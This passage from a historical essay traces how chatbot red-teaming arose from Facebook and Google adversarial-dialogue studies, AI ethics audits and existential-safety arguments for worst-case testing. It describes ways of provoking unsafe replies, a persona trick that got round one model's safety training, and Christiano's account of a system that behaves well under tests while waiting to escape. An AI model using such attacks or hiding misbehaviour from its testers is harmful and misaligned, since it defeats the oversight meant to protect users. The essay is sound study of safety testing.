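In all four rounds the workers wrote the offensive text themselves, and no chatbot answered them. Dinan and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that the same strategy might make text-generating models safe. Dinan and her co-author Jason Weston tried it with other researchers in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021). This time, crowdworkers talked to chatbots and tried to make them say something offensive.

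The attackers were English speakers in the United States who found the job on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers told them to talk naturally while trying to goad the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation had 14 turns. After each chatbot reply, the worker estimated what share of the population would consider it unsafe, choosing from nearly 0%, under 10%, under 50%, or 50% and above. At least three other workers then checked the labels. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages.

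The researchers also studied what made an attacker successful. When new instructions told workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing, the chatbots gave more unsafe replies and the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages. Workers improved with practice, both within a conversation and from one to the next, and those who did well at the start were more likely to return. Offensive messages were still more effective individually, drawing offensive replies about a third of the time, compared with 12.9% for safe messages.

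These findings make it harder to rank chatbots by how often testers break them, because the result depends partly on who the testers are, what they have been told and how long they have been testing. Xu and colleagues warned against using their raw counts for such a ranking, though the counts do suggest large differences. The chatbots ranged from DialoGPT, with 345 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to versions of Facebook's BlenderBot with 2.7 billion. Workers drew offensive replies from the ordinary BlenderBot 29.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for one with a safety filter and 89.5% for a version the researchers had deliberately made hostile.

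The researchers used the conversations to train a new classifier, which they placed between the chatbot and its user. If the classifier flagged a message from either side, the chatbot changed the subject. In one test, a user mentioned making fun of old people. The ordinary BlenderBot agreed that old people were gross, while the filtered one replied, "How about we talk about Gary Numan?" The researchers called their second approach baking in safety. They used a classifier to find offensive exchanges in the chatbot's training data and replaced the replies with similar changes of subject. The chatbot then needed no separate filter, which matters when a company publishes a model because anyone who downloads it can remove a filter.

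The researchers showed each chatbot the same 180 hostile conversations and had people judge its next reply. The ordinary BlenderBot gave a safe reply 55% of the time, and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did so 59.4% of the time. Baking in safety raised BlenderBot's figure to 78.3%, and the new filter raised it to 94.4%. Neither change made people measurably less willing to talk to it.

The 94.4% figure probably overstates the filtered chatbot's safety. The 180 conversations were fixed, so an attacker who saw the subject change to Gary Numan could not try again with a different question. The researchers had good reason to fix them, since differences between workers would otherwise have affected the comparison, but the test could not show how the chatbot would respond to a persistent attacker. The filter had also learned from uncertain labels, because the workers who checked the collected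 conversations often disagreed about what was offensive. Their agreement was 0.53 when they chose only between offensive and safe, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Some failures were subtle. When asked whether it would kill someone if no one could see, the filtered BlenderBot said that was a tough question and that it didn't know if it could. Xu and colleagues asked whether a 5.6% failure rate under attack was acceptable for a chatbot in public use, but did not suggest an answer. They published the conversations for other researchers to use, and researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic drew on this work in 2022.

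### Google's attacks on LaMDA

Google reported a similar exercise in January 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of chatbots with up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as BlenderBot. The researchers collected 8,000 conversations of five to ten turns for work on safety. In some, people talked about anything they liked. In others, they raised a subject they considered sensitive or tried to provoke the chatbot.

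It is not entirely clear who provoked the chatbot. Thoppilan and colleagues call the participants crowdworkers in one place and refer to "expert analysts" in another. In an appendix, they describe a mix of employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers, all from the United States. They count 106 volunteers, some more than once, and 20 crowdworkers across all three kinds of conversation. If the appendix is right, Google relied heavily on its own staff, as social media companies had done when they began to judge what was harmful.

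Google's instructions were more detailed than Facebook's. Google told attackers to try to provoke an unsafe reply on every turn, and to be "as creatively provocative as possible". When attackers succeeded, they pressed a thumbs-down button and could choose a reason, such as harmful content, misinformation or unfair bias. They were to stop if they had not succeeded after ten exchanges. Google warned participants that the chatbot had no safety filters, let them end a session if they were uncomfortable, and promised not to link what they typed to them personally.

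Facebook had mostly let crowdworkers decide what was offensive. Google gave its crowdworkers written rules, which its research team had based on the company's published AI Principles. The rules covered violence, slurs, sexual content, conspiracy theories, medical and financial advice, and the promotion of regulated goods such as alcohol, tobacco and fireworks. The rule on regulated goods sounds like an internet company's content policy, but Thoppilan and colleagues do not cite one. They write that the rules are consistent with a recent research survey of the risks of language models, but do not say that the survey was their source.

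Three crowdworkers checked each reply against the rules. Google used their labels to train LaMDA to predict whether its own draft replies were unsafe, so the same model wrote and filtered replies. It wrote several drafts, discarded those it rated too unsafe, and sent the best of the rest. Google also used the safety and quality ratings to pick 800,000 turns of good conversation out of 2.5 million, and trained LaMDA further on those.

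Google held out 1,166 of the hostile conversations as a test. Without the safety training, larger models did not do much better on it than smaller ones. The training improved LaMDA considerably, but it still gave unsafe replies more often than crowdworkers answering the same messages. Because extra size alone would not make chatbots safe, researchers had reason to keep attacking them as they grew.

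Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that most of their attackers could find common problems but not rare ones, which might be the most severe. They recommended testing continuously with a more varied group and rewarding people for finding new kinds of failure.

### Ethics, security or product quality?

None of these teams called its attacks red-teaming, although *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had recommended red-teaming for AI in 2018. Dinan and colleagues wrote of "breakers", Xu and colleagues of "adversarial" conversations, and Thoppilan and colleagues of "adversarial testing". They followed much of the same procedure as red teams, as did the tiger teams of the 1970s, which didn't use the term either.

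Their reasons varied. Dinan and colleagues were worried about trolls in public forums and about people like those who had attacked Tay. They stressed "the necessity of guarding against adversarially offensive behavior on the part of humans". They pursued this trust-and-safety aim with a method from computer security. They pictured the attacker as a hostile member of the public, but did not describe that person's aims and resources the way a security team would.

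Xu and colleagues also saw the problem as one of product quality. They wanted a chatbot that was "both safe and engaging", and pointed out that one which always gave non-committal replies would be safe but dull. They therefore asked people which of two chatbots they would prefer to talk to for a long time, and counted a safety measure as successful only if the chatbot remained engaging. The paper's ethics section deals mainly with the limits of their work. For instance, all their judges were in the United States, and going by majority opinion could miss what offends a minority. Research on toxic and biased text informed the work throughout, but neither Facebook paper credits it with the idea of paying people to attack chatbots.

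Google describes its work on LaMDA in terms from several fields. *LaMDA* (2022), Google Research's blog post announcing the results, says that chatbots "should adhere to Responsible AI practices", a phrase that companies use for ethical concerns such as fairness. Thoppilan and colleagues compare their testing to Google's bug bounty programme, a practice from computer security, and they had experts in fairness, user experience and machine learning check the labelling task. They also write that their safety work "can be understood as a process for AI value alignment, at a high level". Existential-safety researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting AI to do what people want. But LaMDA's rules don't mention loss of control over AI or any threat to humanity's survival, so the phrase is weak evidence that those researchers influenced the tests.

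None of the three papers says that a bad result should stop a release. Xu and colleagues left open what failure rate would be acceptable. Thoppilan and colleagues presented LaMDA as a recipe that Google might eventually turn into products, but set no minimum safety score for them.

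## What did AI ethics research contribute?

AI ethics researchers influenced what red teams looked for more than how they attacked, because the researchers measured several kinds of harm and helped put them on a single list. They had learned about some of those harms from other fields.

### Toxic text without an attacker

A language model can produce abuse even when nobody is trying to provoke it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half and had five language models write a new second half. They scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial tool that estimates the probability that readers will find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. They counted a text as toxic if that probability was at least 50%.

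A language model's output is partly random, so Gehman and colleagues had each model generate 25 endings for every opening and measured the share of openings for which at least one ending was toxic. For non-toxic openings, the share was 50% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and between 44% and 60% for the other four models. For toxic openings, it was between 82% and 90%.

The 50% figure sounds worse than it is, because it covers 25 attempts. If p is the chance that a single ending is toxic, the chance of at least one toxic ending is:

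1 − (1 − p)²⁵

If every opening carried the same risk, a p of about 2.7% would be enough to give 50%. A rate of 2.7% is still high for a product with many users. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on one of Google's language models, says that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be "very problematic" for applications.

Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking a list of swear words lowered its toxicity figure for harmless openings only from 48% to 43%. Further training on inoffensive text lowered it to 23%, and a much slower method, which steered the model away from toxic language during generation, lowered it to 17%. They suspected that the model had learned toxic language from its training text. About 4.3% of those documents were toxic by the same measure, although OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit forums.

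Developers soon adopted the test. Google's researchers used the prompts and Perspective API to test GLaM. Anthropic's researchers used the same prompts in the fixed tests, where one of their models looked safer than it did under live attack.

Perspective API, the tool used to measure toxicity, came from content moderation. Its makers had trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and they defined a toxic comment partly as one likely to make people leave a discussion, a concern for moderators. Ethics researchers had found that tools of this kind overestimate the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man" and of text in African American English. Gehman and colleagues warned that a developer who used Perspective API to clean training data might remove writing by African American authors.

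Perez and colleagues at DeepMind complained instead that Perspective API ignored the earlier part of a conversation and was therefore inaccurate on chatbot replies. They trained their own classifier on Facebook's chatbot conversations. DeepMind's red team looked for a harm that ethics researchers had measured, but used data from chatbot research to detect it.

### Collecting the harms

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that language models trained on ever larger collections of web text could harm marginalised groups. One of their examples was text that refers to "women doctors" as if a doctor were normally a man, which a filter for offensive language would let through. They also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect data faster than they can record what is in it. They relied on argument and earlier research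 rather than a new experiment.

Researchers at DeepMind brought many such concerns together. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- leaks of private or sensitive information
- misinformation
- malicious uses, such as fraud and disinformation
- harms that arise when people talk to a chatbot, for instance because they trust it as they would a person
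- environmental and economic harms, such as worse jobs and unequal access

In 2022 the team published a shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022). They explained that they had held workshops at DeepMind to imagine what might go wrong, then searched the literature for anything they had missed. They separated risks that researchers had already observed from those they only anticipated. They counted religious bias as observed because an earlier study had found that GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. The 2021 version also gave an invented prompt and harmful reply for each risk, which a tester could easily have turned into a test.

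For this taxonomy, Weidinger and colleagues drew on research in AI safety as well as AI ethics, linguistics, and race and gender studies, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, was known for his work on alignment. But they left out risks that depended on abilities several years away, or on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They referred readers to the literature on existential risk for some of these. A red team that took its categories from the taxonomy would have had no reason to test for anything that could cause human extinction.

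### From the taxonomy to the red teams

Irving and Amelia Glaese worked on both the taxonomy and DeepMind's red-teaming study, which came out only about two months later. This overlap is good evidence that ideas passed directly from one project to the other. It does not show that ethics researchers were the first to raise every harm in the study, and concerns about bias, leaked data and misinformation have quite different histories.

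Testing for bias against groups is the part of red-teaming that comes most clearly from ethics research. In 2019 Emily Sheng and colleagues gave language models 60 short openings that mentioned different groups of people, and compared what the models wrote about each. Perez and colleagues later made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale, using one model to generate questions about many groups and checking which groups the chatbot discussed most offensively on average. Testing for bias also changed how the tests were designed. A security tester can report one successful break-in, but Weidinger and colleagues point out that some stereotypes may only be detectable over many samples.

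The concern about leaked personal data came more from computer security than from AI ethics. Perez and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nicholas Carlini and others, presented at a security conference, which showed that language models can memorise and repeat confidential details from their training text. Weidinger and colleagues listed this risk but did not discover it. Anthropic's crowdworkers also looked for personal information, and Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 such attacks in their data.

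Misinformation has a more mixed history. Perez and colleagues cited a 2021 paper by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans as evidence that models produce it. Evans worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the centres of existential-safety research. Perez and colleagues gave misinformation as a reason for testing models but did not build a test for it, probably because a classifier needs factual information to recognise a falsehood, whereas it can recognise an insult from its wording.

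Anthropic used the taxonomies at a later stage. It gave its crowdworkers a few example topics but otherwise let them decide what to attack. Reviewers then labeled a sample of 1,000 conversations, using up to two of 20 tags for each. The tags were based partly on two published taxonomies, apparently including DeepMind's. Discrimination and hate speech were among the five most common. Others, such as "Terrorism & organized crime", resembled categories in a social network's rules. Ganguli and colleagues say they could instead have told testers to work through a taxonomy, but had not tried this. In this study, ethics research influenced how Anthropic classified the attacks more than it influenced what the attackers chose to do.

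Neither lab tested for everything on DeepMind's list. Their red teams looked for harms that a tester could see in a chatbot's reply, such as an insult or a leaked phone number. They left out the model's electricity use and its effect on people's jobs, which a tester can't see in a reply.

Testers can use a taxonomy of harms to decide what to look for, but they still have to judge how much each failure matters. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) describes such lists as invaluable for mapping harms but too broad for judging a particular product. For example, false information may be a high risk when someone asks about politics but a low one when someone wants help with a story.

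### Audits, the ethics researchers' own way of testing

While labs were learning to attack chatbots, ethics researchers were developing audits. The best known is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared error rates by gender and skin tone. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

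An average over all the photographs would have hidden most of that difference. Buolamwini and Gebru found it because they chose which groups to compare, and they could publish it without any company's permission. The companies they named, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, released new versions within months, and a follow-up audit found that these made fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, proposed a way for a company's internal auditors to examine an AI system before it goes on sale. Outsiders can usually test a product only after that point. The auditors would set the scope of the audit, identify the people the system might affect, collect documents on how the developers built it, test it, and then decide with the developers what to change. The tests would include adversarial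 testing, in which the auditors try to make the system fail.

Two years before the DeepMind and Anthropic papers, ethics researchers had described attacking a system on its maker's behalf before its release. Their framework is the best candidate for an origin of the method in ethics research. But the attacks were one step in a longer procedure that judged the product against the company's stated principles, and Anthropic's researchers compared their own method to the chatbot studies.

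Twitter tried a third approach in August 2021, when its ethics team offered prizes for finding bias in its picture-cropping algorithm. The team borrowed the idea of a bug bounty from computer security and ran the contest at DEF CON. Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500. He altered computer-generated faces and showed that the algorithm scored them higher when they looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

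The table compares these approaches with red-teaming as labs practised it in 2022.

| Type of test | Who chooses the questions | Who sees the results | Who can be held to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Independent researchers | Anyone who reads the study | The companies it names, through publicity |
| Internal audit | The company's auditors, guided by its principles | The company, which may publish a summary | The developers, but only by their own managers |
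| Bias bounty | Entrants, within the company's rules | The company, and the public if entrants publish | The company, if the findings become known |
| Lab red-teaming | The lab, or testers it has chosen | The lab, which decides what to release | The lab, for whatever it chooses to disclose |

Red-teaming and internal audits have much the same weakness, since both leave the company in control of the findings. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. An internal audit at least leaves documents that someone could check later, whereas a red team may leave only a collection of the model's bad answers.

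Anthropic was unusually open by this standard, because it published 38,961 of its red team's attacks. But Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations have strong reasons not to share such findings, and that their own team had decided what to release "in a vacuum".

### The ethics case against red-teaming

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief for Data & Society by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, objects mainly to relying on red-teaming alone. Feffer and colleagues cite it as arguing that red teams should work from concrete definitions of harm and that developers should also use other kinds of evaluation. Two of the brief's five authors, Ranjit Singh and Borhane Blili-Hamelin, later helped write the report on public red-teaming discussed earlier, so they were evidently willing to see more red-teaming if the public could take part.

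Feffer and colleagues criticised red-teaming at a conference on AI ethics. They argue that it cannot address harms such as a model's effect on the environment, or problems that arise when many organisations use the same model. For example, if one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, all the others using that model may do the same.

They also think that researchers have put too much effort into harms that people disagree about. Of the 104 papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with these contested harms, including hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that they believed everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private information. Hate speech is one of the harms that ethics researchers did most to bring to developers' attention, so they are partly criticising a focus that their own field helped create. But the contested group is broad and also includes instructions for making bombs.

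Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises. Testers found problems in all six, but no developer decided against releasing its model. The researchers suggest that a company's own staff may never recommend withholding a model because they have conflicting interests, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to enforce it. Six published cases are too few to establish how often red-teaming stops a release, and they may be unrepresentative, since a company that abandoned a model would have little reason to publish a report on it. They do show that a company can find serious faults through red-teaming and still release the model without explaining how it reached that decision.

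Another criticism concerns who decides what is harmful. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide, and all of them were in the United States. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, ten were Black and one was Hispanic. Some of the people a model is most likely to insult therefore had little say in what counted as an insult. Feffer and colleagues recommend involving marginalised people directly, although they admit that this is hard.

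The main reply to these critics is that red teams find problems nobody has thought to list. Feffer and colleagues accept this, and report that in every case they studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. At Anthropic, reviewers often had to use the tag "Other". The company's staff also found they could get round one model's safety training by asking it to play a malevolent character, a trick that does not appear in the crowdworkers' published attacks and that an auditor with a fixed checklist would probably not have tried.

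But open-ended testing can also miss harms that researchers have already listed. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues warned that language models could help people write code for cyberattacks. Anthropic had trained its models partly on computer code, yet Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks of this kind among the tens of thousands they collected. They concluded that it might be worth combining a taxonomy with free exploration. That seems right, and it would answer the complaint that red-teaming is too haphazard, though it would not give anyone outside the company a say in what happens next.

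### A practice many of them distrust

Timnit Gebru's career shows why many ethics researchers care so much about control. She co-wrote *Gender Shades*, the internal audit framework and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. *Stochastic Parrots* criticized the kind of model that Google, her employer, was building. Google objected to the paper and asked for it to be withdrawn or for its employees' names to be removed. Gebru left the company in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

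The labs later tested for many of the harms that AI ethics researchers had described, but they did not always adopt the remedies. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to spend money on choosing and documenting their data, which has to happen before training. By the time a red team attacks a model, the developer has already built it and has a reason to release it.

Ethics researchers contributed to red-teaming even when they distrusted it, because the labs could use their published research without their approval. Some also took part directly. OpenAI recruited fairness experts to test GPT-4, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the Twitter team behind the bias bounty, helped to organise the public attack on chatbots at DEF CON in 2023.

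## What had researchers concerned with existential risk proposed?

Existential-safety researchers favored attacking AI systems because they feared that a powerful system could behave well almost all the time and then do something irreversible in a situation nobody had tested. From 2016 they developed this fear into a technical argument for looking for rare failures before a system goes into use. Some also urged AI companies to set up red teams.

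### Why random tests miss rare failures

Developers usually test a model on a sample of typical inputs and measure its average performance. That is enough when mistakes do little harm. But if a single mistake could be catastrophic, the developer needs to know the worst that the system might do.

Suppose a system fails catastrophically on one input in a million, and its developer tries 10,000 inputs at random. The developer has about a 1% chance of seeing even one failure, calculated with the same formula that gave the chance of at least one toxic ending in 25 attempts. The table shows how many random tests the developer would need to have a better chance of finding one.

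| Random tests | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 95.0% |

Users will eventually try far more inputs than the developer did. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of developers who can pay people to check a few tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, but not the hundreds of millions that the model produces in use. If one output in a million is a failure, people checking 30,000 outputs have about a 3% chance of finding a failure, while 300 million outputs would contain about 300.

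Running more random tests may be prohibitively expensive. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker that decides one crash caused by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. With random tests, the company would have to drive the car at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is safe enough to sell. Alternatively, it could look for the situations in which the car is most likely to crash and test those.

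A search for failures does better than random testing only if the failures have something in common that the searcher can guess or learn. For example, sharp bends probably cause more crashes than straight roads, so a tester can start with them. If a system failed only on one arbitrary string of digits, a clever tester might do no better than one who picked inputs at random.

### From a cleaning robot to the worst case

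*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by mistakes in designing or training an AI system. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They used the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it, cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it, or carry habits that were safe in an office into a factory, where they are dangerous.

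The factory example belongs to the last of their five research problems, robustness to distributional shift. The problem arises when a system receives inputs unlike those it learned from and makes a bad decision, perhaps without any sign that something is wrong. This comes close to the worst-case argument, but none of the five problems is about deliberately attacking a system.

Amodei and colleagues also avoided resting their case on superintelligence, because they thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Existential-safety researchers still used the paper. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, cite it alongside Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the problem of aligning powerful AI. But a company making cleaning robots would have had good reason to work on all five problems even if it had no concern about existential risk.

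Paul Christiano, one of the six, connected the problem to adversarial search. In a February 2018 essay, which he revised in January 2019 as *Worst-case guarantees*, he argued that powerful systems might quickly cause irreversible damage if they failed. Developers would therefore need assurance that a system would never fail too badly, even in rare or unfamiliar circumstances. He thought the difficulty of getting this assurance was one of the most likely reasons that AI built with existing methods might prove impossible to align.

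Christiano was most interested in what he called malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. A robot that drops a plate because it is clumsy, by contrast, has failed in a benign way.

He discussed three ways to prevent such failures. The first was adversarial training, in which a developer builds a second system, the adversary, to search for inputs that make the model fail catastrophically, and then trains the model on those inputs. If the adversary eventually found no more, the developer could hope that none remained. The second was verification, a mathematical proof that no input leads to a catastrophe. This requires a precise definition of catastrophe, which nobody has. The third was transparency, which means examining the inside of the model to see when it would misbehave.

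Christiano explained the value of transparency with a story about aliens who breed people to solve mathematical problems. After several generations of removing anyone who refused, the aliens might conclude from their tests that people always work faithfully on any problem they are given. If the aliens could read minds, they might learn that people work only because they fear death, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. Testing would not reveal this unless the aliens happened to offer a convincing way out.

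Christiano also explained why adversarial training might not be enough. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. The adversary would find the twentieth after about 12 days, but the thirtieth would take 34 years. The world is far more complicated than any training procedure, so it would produce failures that the adversary never reached. Christiano hoped to make the adversary's job easier, and thought the approach was more likely to work if the overseer, who decides what counts as a catastrophe, was much smarter than the model. A reader of the essay objected that the adversary has to find every way the system can fail, since the system could still fail in any way the adversary missed. Even if the search succeeded, the developer would have trouble knowing it.

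Christiano thought that a team with any doubts about its methods should treat one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. If the team simply trained the failure away, it might be left with only the failures that people could not understand. He was stricter in this respect than Anthropic, which later trained its models on the failures its crowdworkers found.

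None of these techniques was new, and Christiano wrote that he was an outsider to the fields that had developed them. For adversarial training, he pointed to research on adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that fool classifiers. His contribution was to explain why someone worried about catastrophe should care about that research.

Evan Hubinger continued this work at OpenAI, with Christiano as his mentor. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, he considers a model that does well on its training data but behaves "unacceptably" on some input after release. A relaxed adversary can describe the kind of situation that would cause this, without producing the dangerous input itself. This would help with situations that a tester can't stage, such as the escape in Christiano's story. Neither essay reports an experiment.

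### Searching for crashes and falls

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and error, in two simulations. In one, the agent drove a car round a randomly generated track, and hitting a wall counted as a catastrophic failure. In the other, the agent had to keep a humanoid body standing, and falling counted as the failure.

By the end of training, the typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 attempts, which left almost no examples for a program to learn to predict falls from. The researchers therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. They trained a neural network on these records to estimate, from the starting position alone, how likely the agent was to fall. They then drew a batch of random starting positions, picked the one with the highest estimated risk, and ran the finished agent from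 there. They repeated this until the agent fell.

The table gives the typical number of runs that each method needed.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, guided search | 750 | 15,000 |

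The first two rows are medians across five agents. In the median case, the guided search needed 198 times fewer runs than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The speedup was smaller because the researchers had to train the network first. Random testing took 77 hours to find a fall. The guided search took 76 minutes, including 70 minutes of training.

Uesato and colleagues trained the humanoid for fewer than 300,000 runs, but a random tester would have needed more runs than that to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. A developer who used as many runs for testing as for training could therefore have seen no failures and wrongly concluded that there were none. The researchers also used random testing to compare 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 runs, they had seen no falls in 36 of them, so they could not tell which of those 36 was safest.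 Using the guided search, they picked out a version that was more than three times as reliable.

The last two rows of the table concern a harder task, estimating how often the agent fails to within a factor of three. A tester who deliberately picks dangerous situations will see too many failures, so each one has to count for less. The method multiplies every failure by this weight:

weight = probability of the situation in normal use ÷ probability of the situation in the test

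If a starting position comes up ten times as often in the test as in normal use, a fall from it counts as a tenth of a fall. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in normal use. Red teams that attack chatbots can show that a model fails, but they usually can't weight their results this way because nobody knows how often an ordinary user would type what the red-teamer typed. Their success rates therefore don't measure how often the model will fail in normal use.

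Guided search works only if the finished agent's failures resemble its earlier ones, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. A humanoid that falls from awkward positions early in training will probably still fall from the most awkward ones later. The method would help less against the malign failures that worried Christiano, because a capable system might misbehave in ways that its weaker predecessors could not.

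The experiment also may not show the influence of researchers concerned with existential risk. Uesato and colleagues use self-driving cars as their main example. They credit research on adversarial examples and statistical work on estimating the probability of rare events, neither of which came from people worried about extinction. Jonathan Uesato later helped write DeepMind's taxonomy of the risks of language models, which drew on ethics and other fields.

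### Stories in which nobody gets hurt

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried adversarial training on a language model, a project that Christiano had proposed. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, the host asked Ziegler whether the work would help reduce existential risk. Ziegler explained how it fit into a larger picture of the alignment problem, which he credited to Christiano. In slides for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Ziegler and colleagues divided alignment into low-stakes problems, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance is what matters, and high-stakes problems, where developers have to avoid the worst case. They offered adversarial training as a way to deal with high-stakes problems.

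The researchers' experiment used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. A classifier checked each new sentence, and the system discarded those it judged injurious. Any injury the classifier missed counted as a catastrophic failure. The team picked this task because people without special training could recognise a failure and a fairly small model could learn to do the same.

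The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 story excerpts that contractors had labelled. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

- Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier rated as safe, which produced about 1,500 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these successful attacks, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got through. This added about 12,500 examples, some of them harmless.
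- Contractors rewrote excerpts with the help of a new tool, which added about 4,900.

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that would make the classifier rate the sentence safest. The contractor still had to make sure that the sentence described someone getting hurt.

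Adversarial training made the classifier harder to beat. Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final version. With the tool, they took 13 and 26 minutes. The failures also seemed to become milder. A researcher examined ten failures of the original classifier, and in the worst, one character tells another to look at his hand and adds, "It's your only one!" In the worst failure of the final classifier, a woman meets her father in the afterlife, which implies only that he has died.

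These figures may make the final classifier look better than it was. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the stronger versions. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures with direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. Search time therefore depends on the people searching as well as on the classifier. Facebook's researchers had reached a similar conclusion about the crowdworkers who attacked their chatbots.

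Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two. Both did well mainly because the researchers had set the system to reject any sentence that scored above about 0.2% for injury. It therefore rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but readers liked the remaining sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones. Such caution is practical when the model can write another sentence, but it would be harder to accept in an assistant that had to answer a particular question.

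The team had run into the problem the project was supposed to address, because failures on ordinary text had become so rare that even 100,000 random excerpts could not show whether one classifier was safer than another. In a later online discussion, a member of the team agreed that it might have been wise to count rejections of harmless sentences as errors too. Looser thresholds would have produced more failures to measure, although the classifiers did not seem to differ much at those thresholds either. For future projects, the researcher was most interested in techniques for finding extremely rare errors. DeepMind's guided search had done this for simulated falls, but no one on the Redwood project had managed it for text.

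### Red-teaming as a policy

Institutions concerned with existential risk also promoted red-teaming by name, though for a different reason. In February 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a third research centre held a workshop in Oxford on "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin chaired it. The participants included Toby Ord and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent in work on existential risk; Ross Anderson, a leading computer security researcher; and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI.

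*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of this workshop. Of its 26 authors, 11 listed the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an affiliation. Three were at OpenAI and one at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. Two others worked for Endgame, a security company, and two for a defence think tank. Peter Eckersley came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

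*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* advised AI researchers to adopt good practice from fields such as computer security, and gave red-teaming as an example that workshop participants thought "clearly valuable" to introduce. It particularly suggested staging cyberattacks with the help of AI, to find out how much skill they required, and attacking machine-learning systems themselves, which researchers had mostly done in theory. It left open who should run the exercises, and whether a red team could find most of the serious weaknesses or would have too much to attack.

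These researchers worked at institutes devoted to existential risk, but they recommended red teaming as a security practice, to guard against people who use AI to do harm on purpose. They did not base the recommendation on the worst-case argument. They distinguished their subject from AI safety, which they described as dealing with unintended harm, though they added that developers should use red teams to look for "safety issues" as well as security vulnerabilities.

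*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* followed two years later, with Brundage, by then at OpenAI, and Avin among its lead authors. Of its 59 authors, ten were at OpenAI and eight at the same two institutes. Others worked at Google, Intel, the RAND Corporation and various universities. The group looked for ways to let outsiders check what a company says about its AI, by turning promises into "verifiable claims" that evidence could support or disprove.

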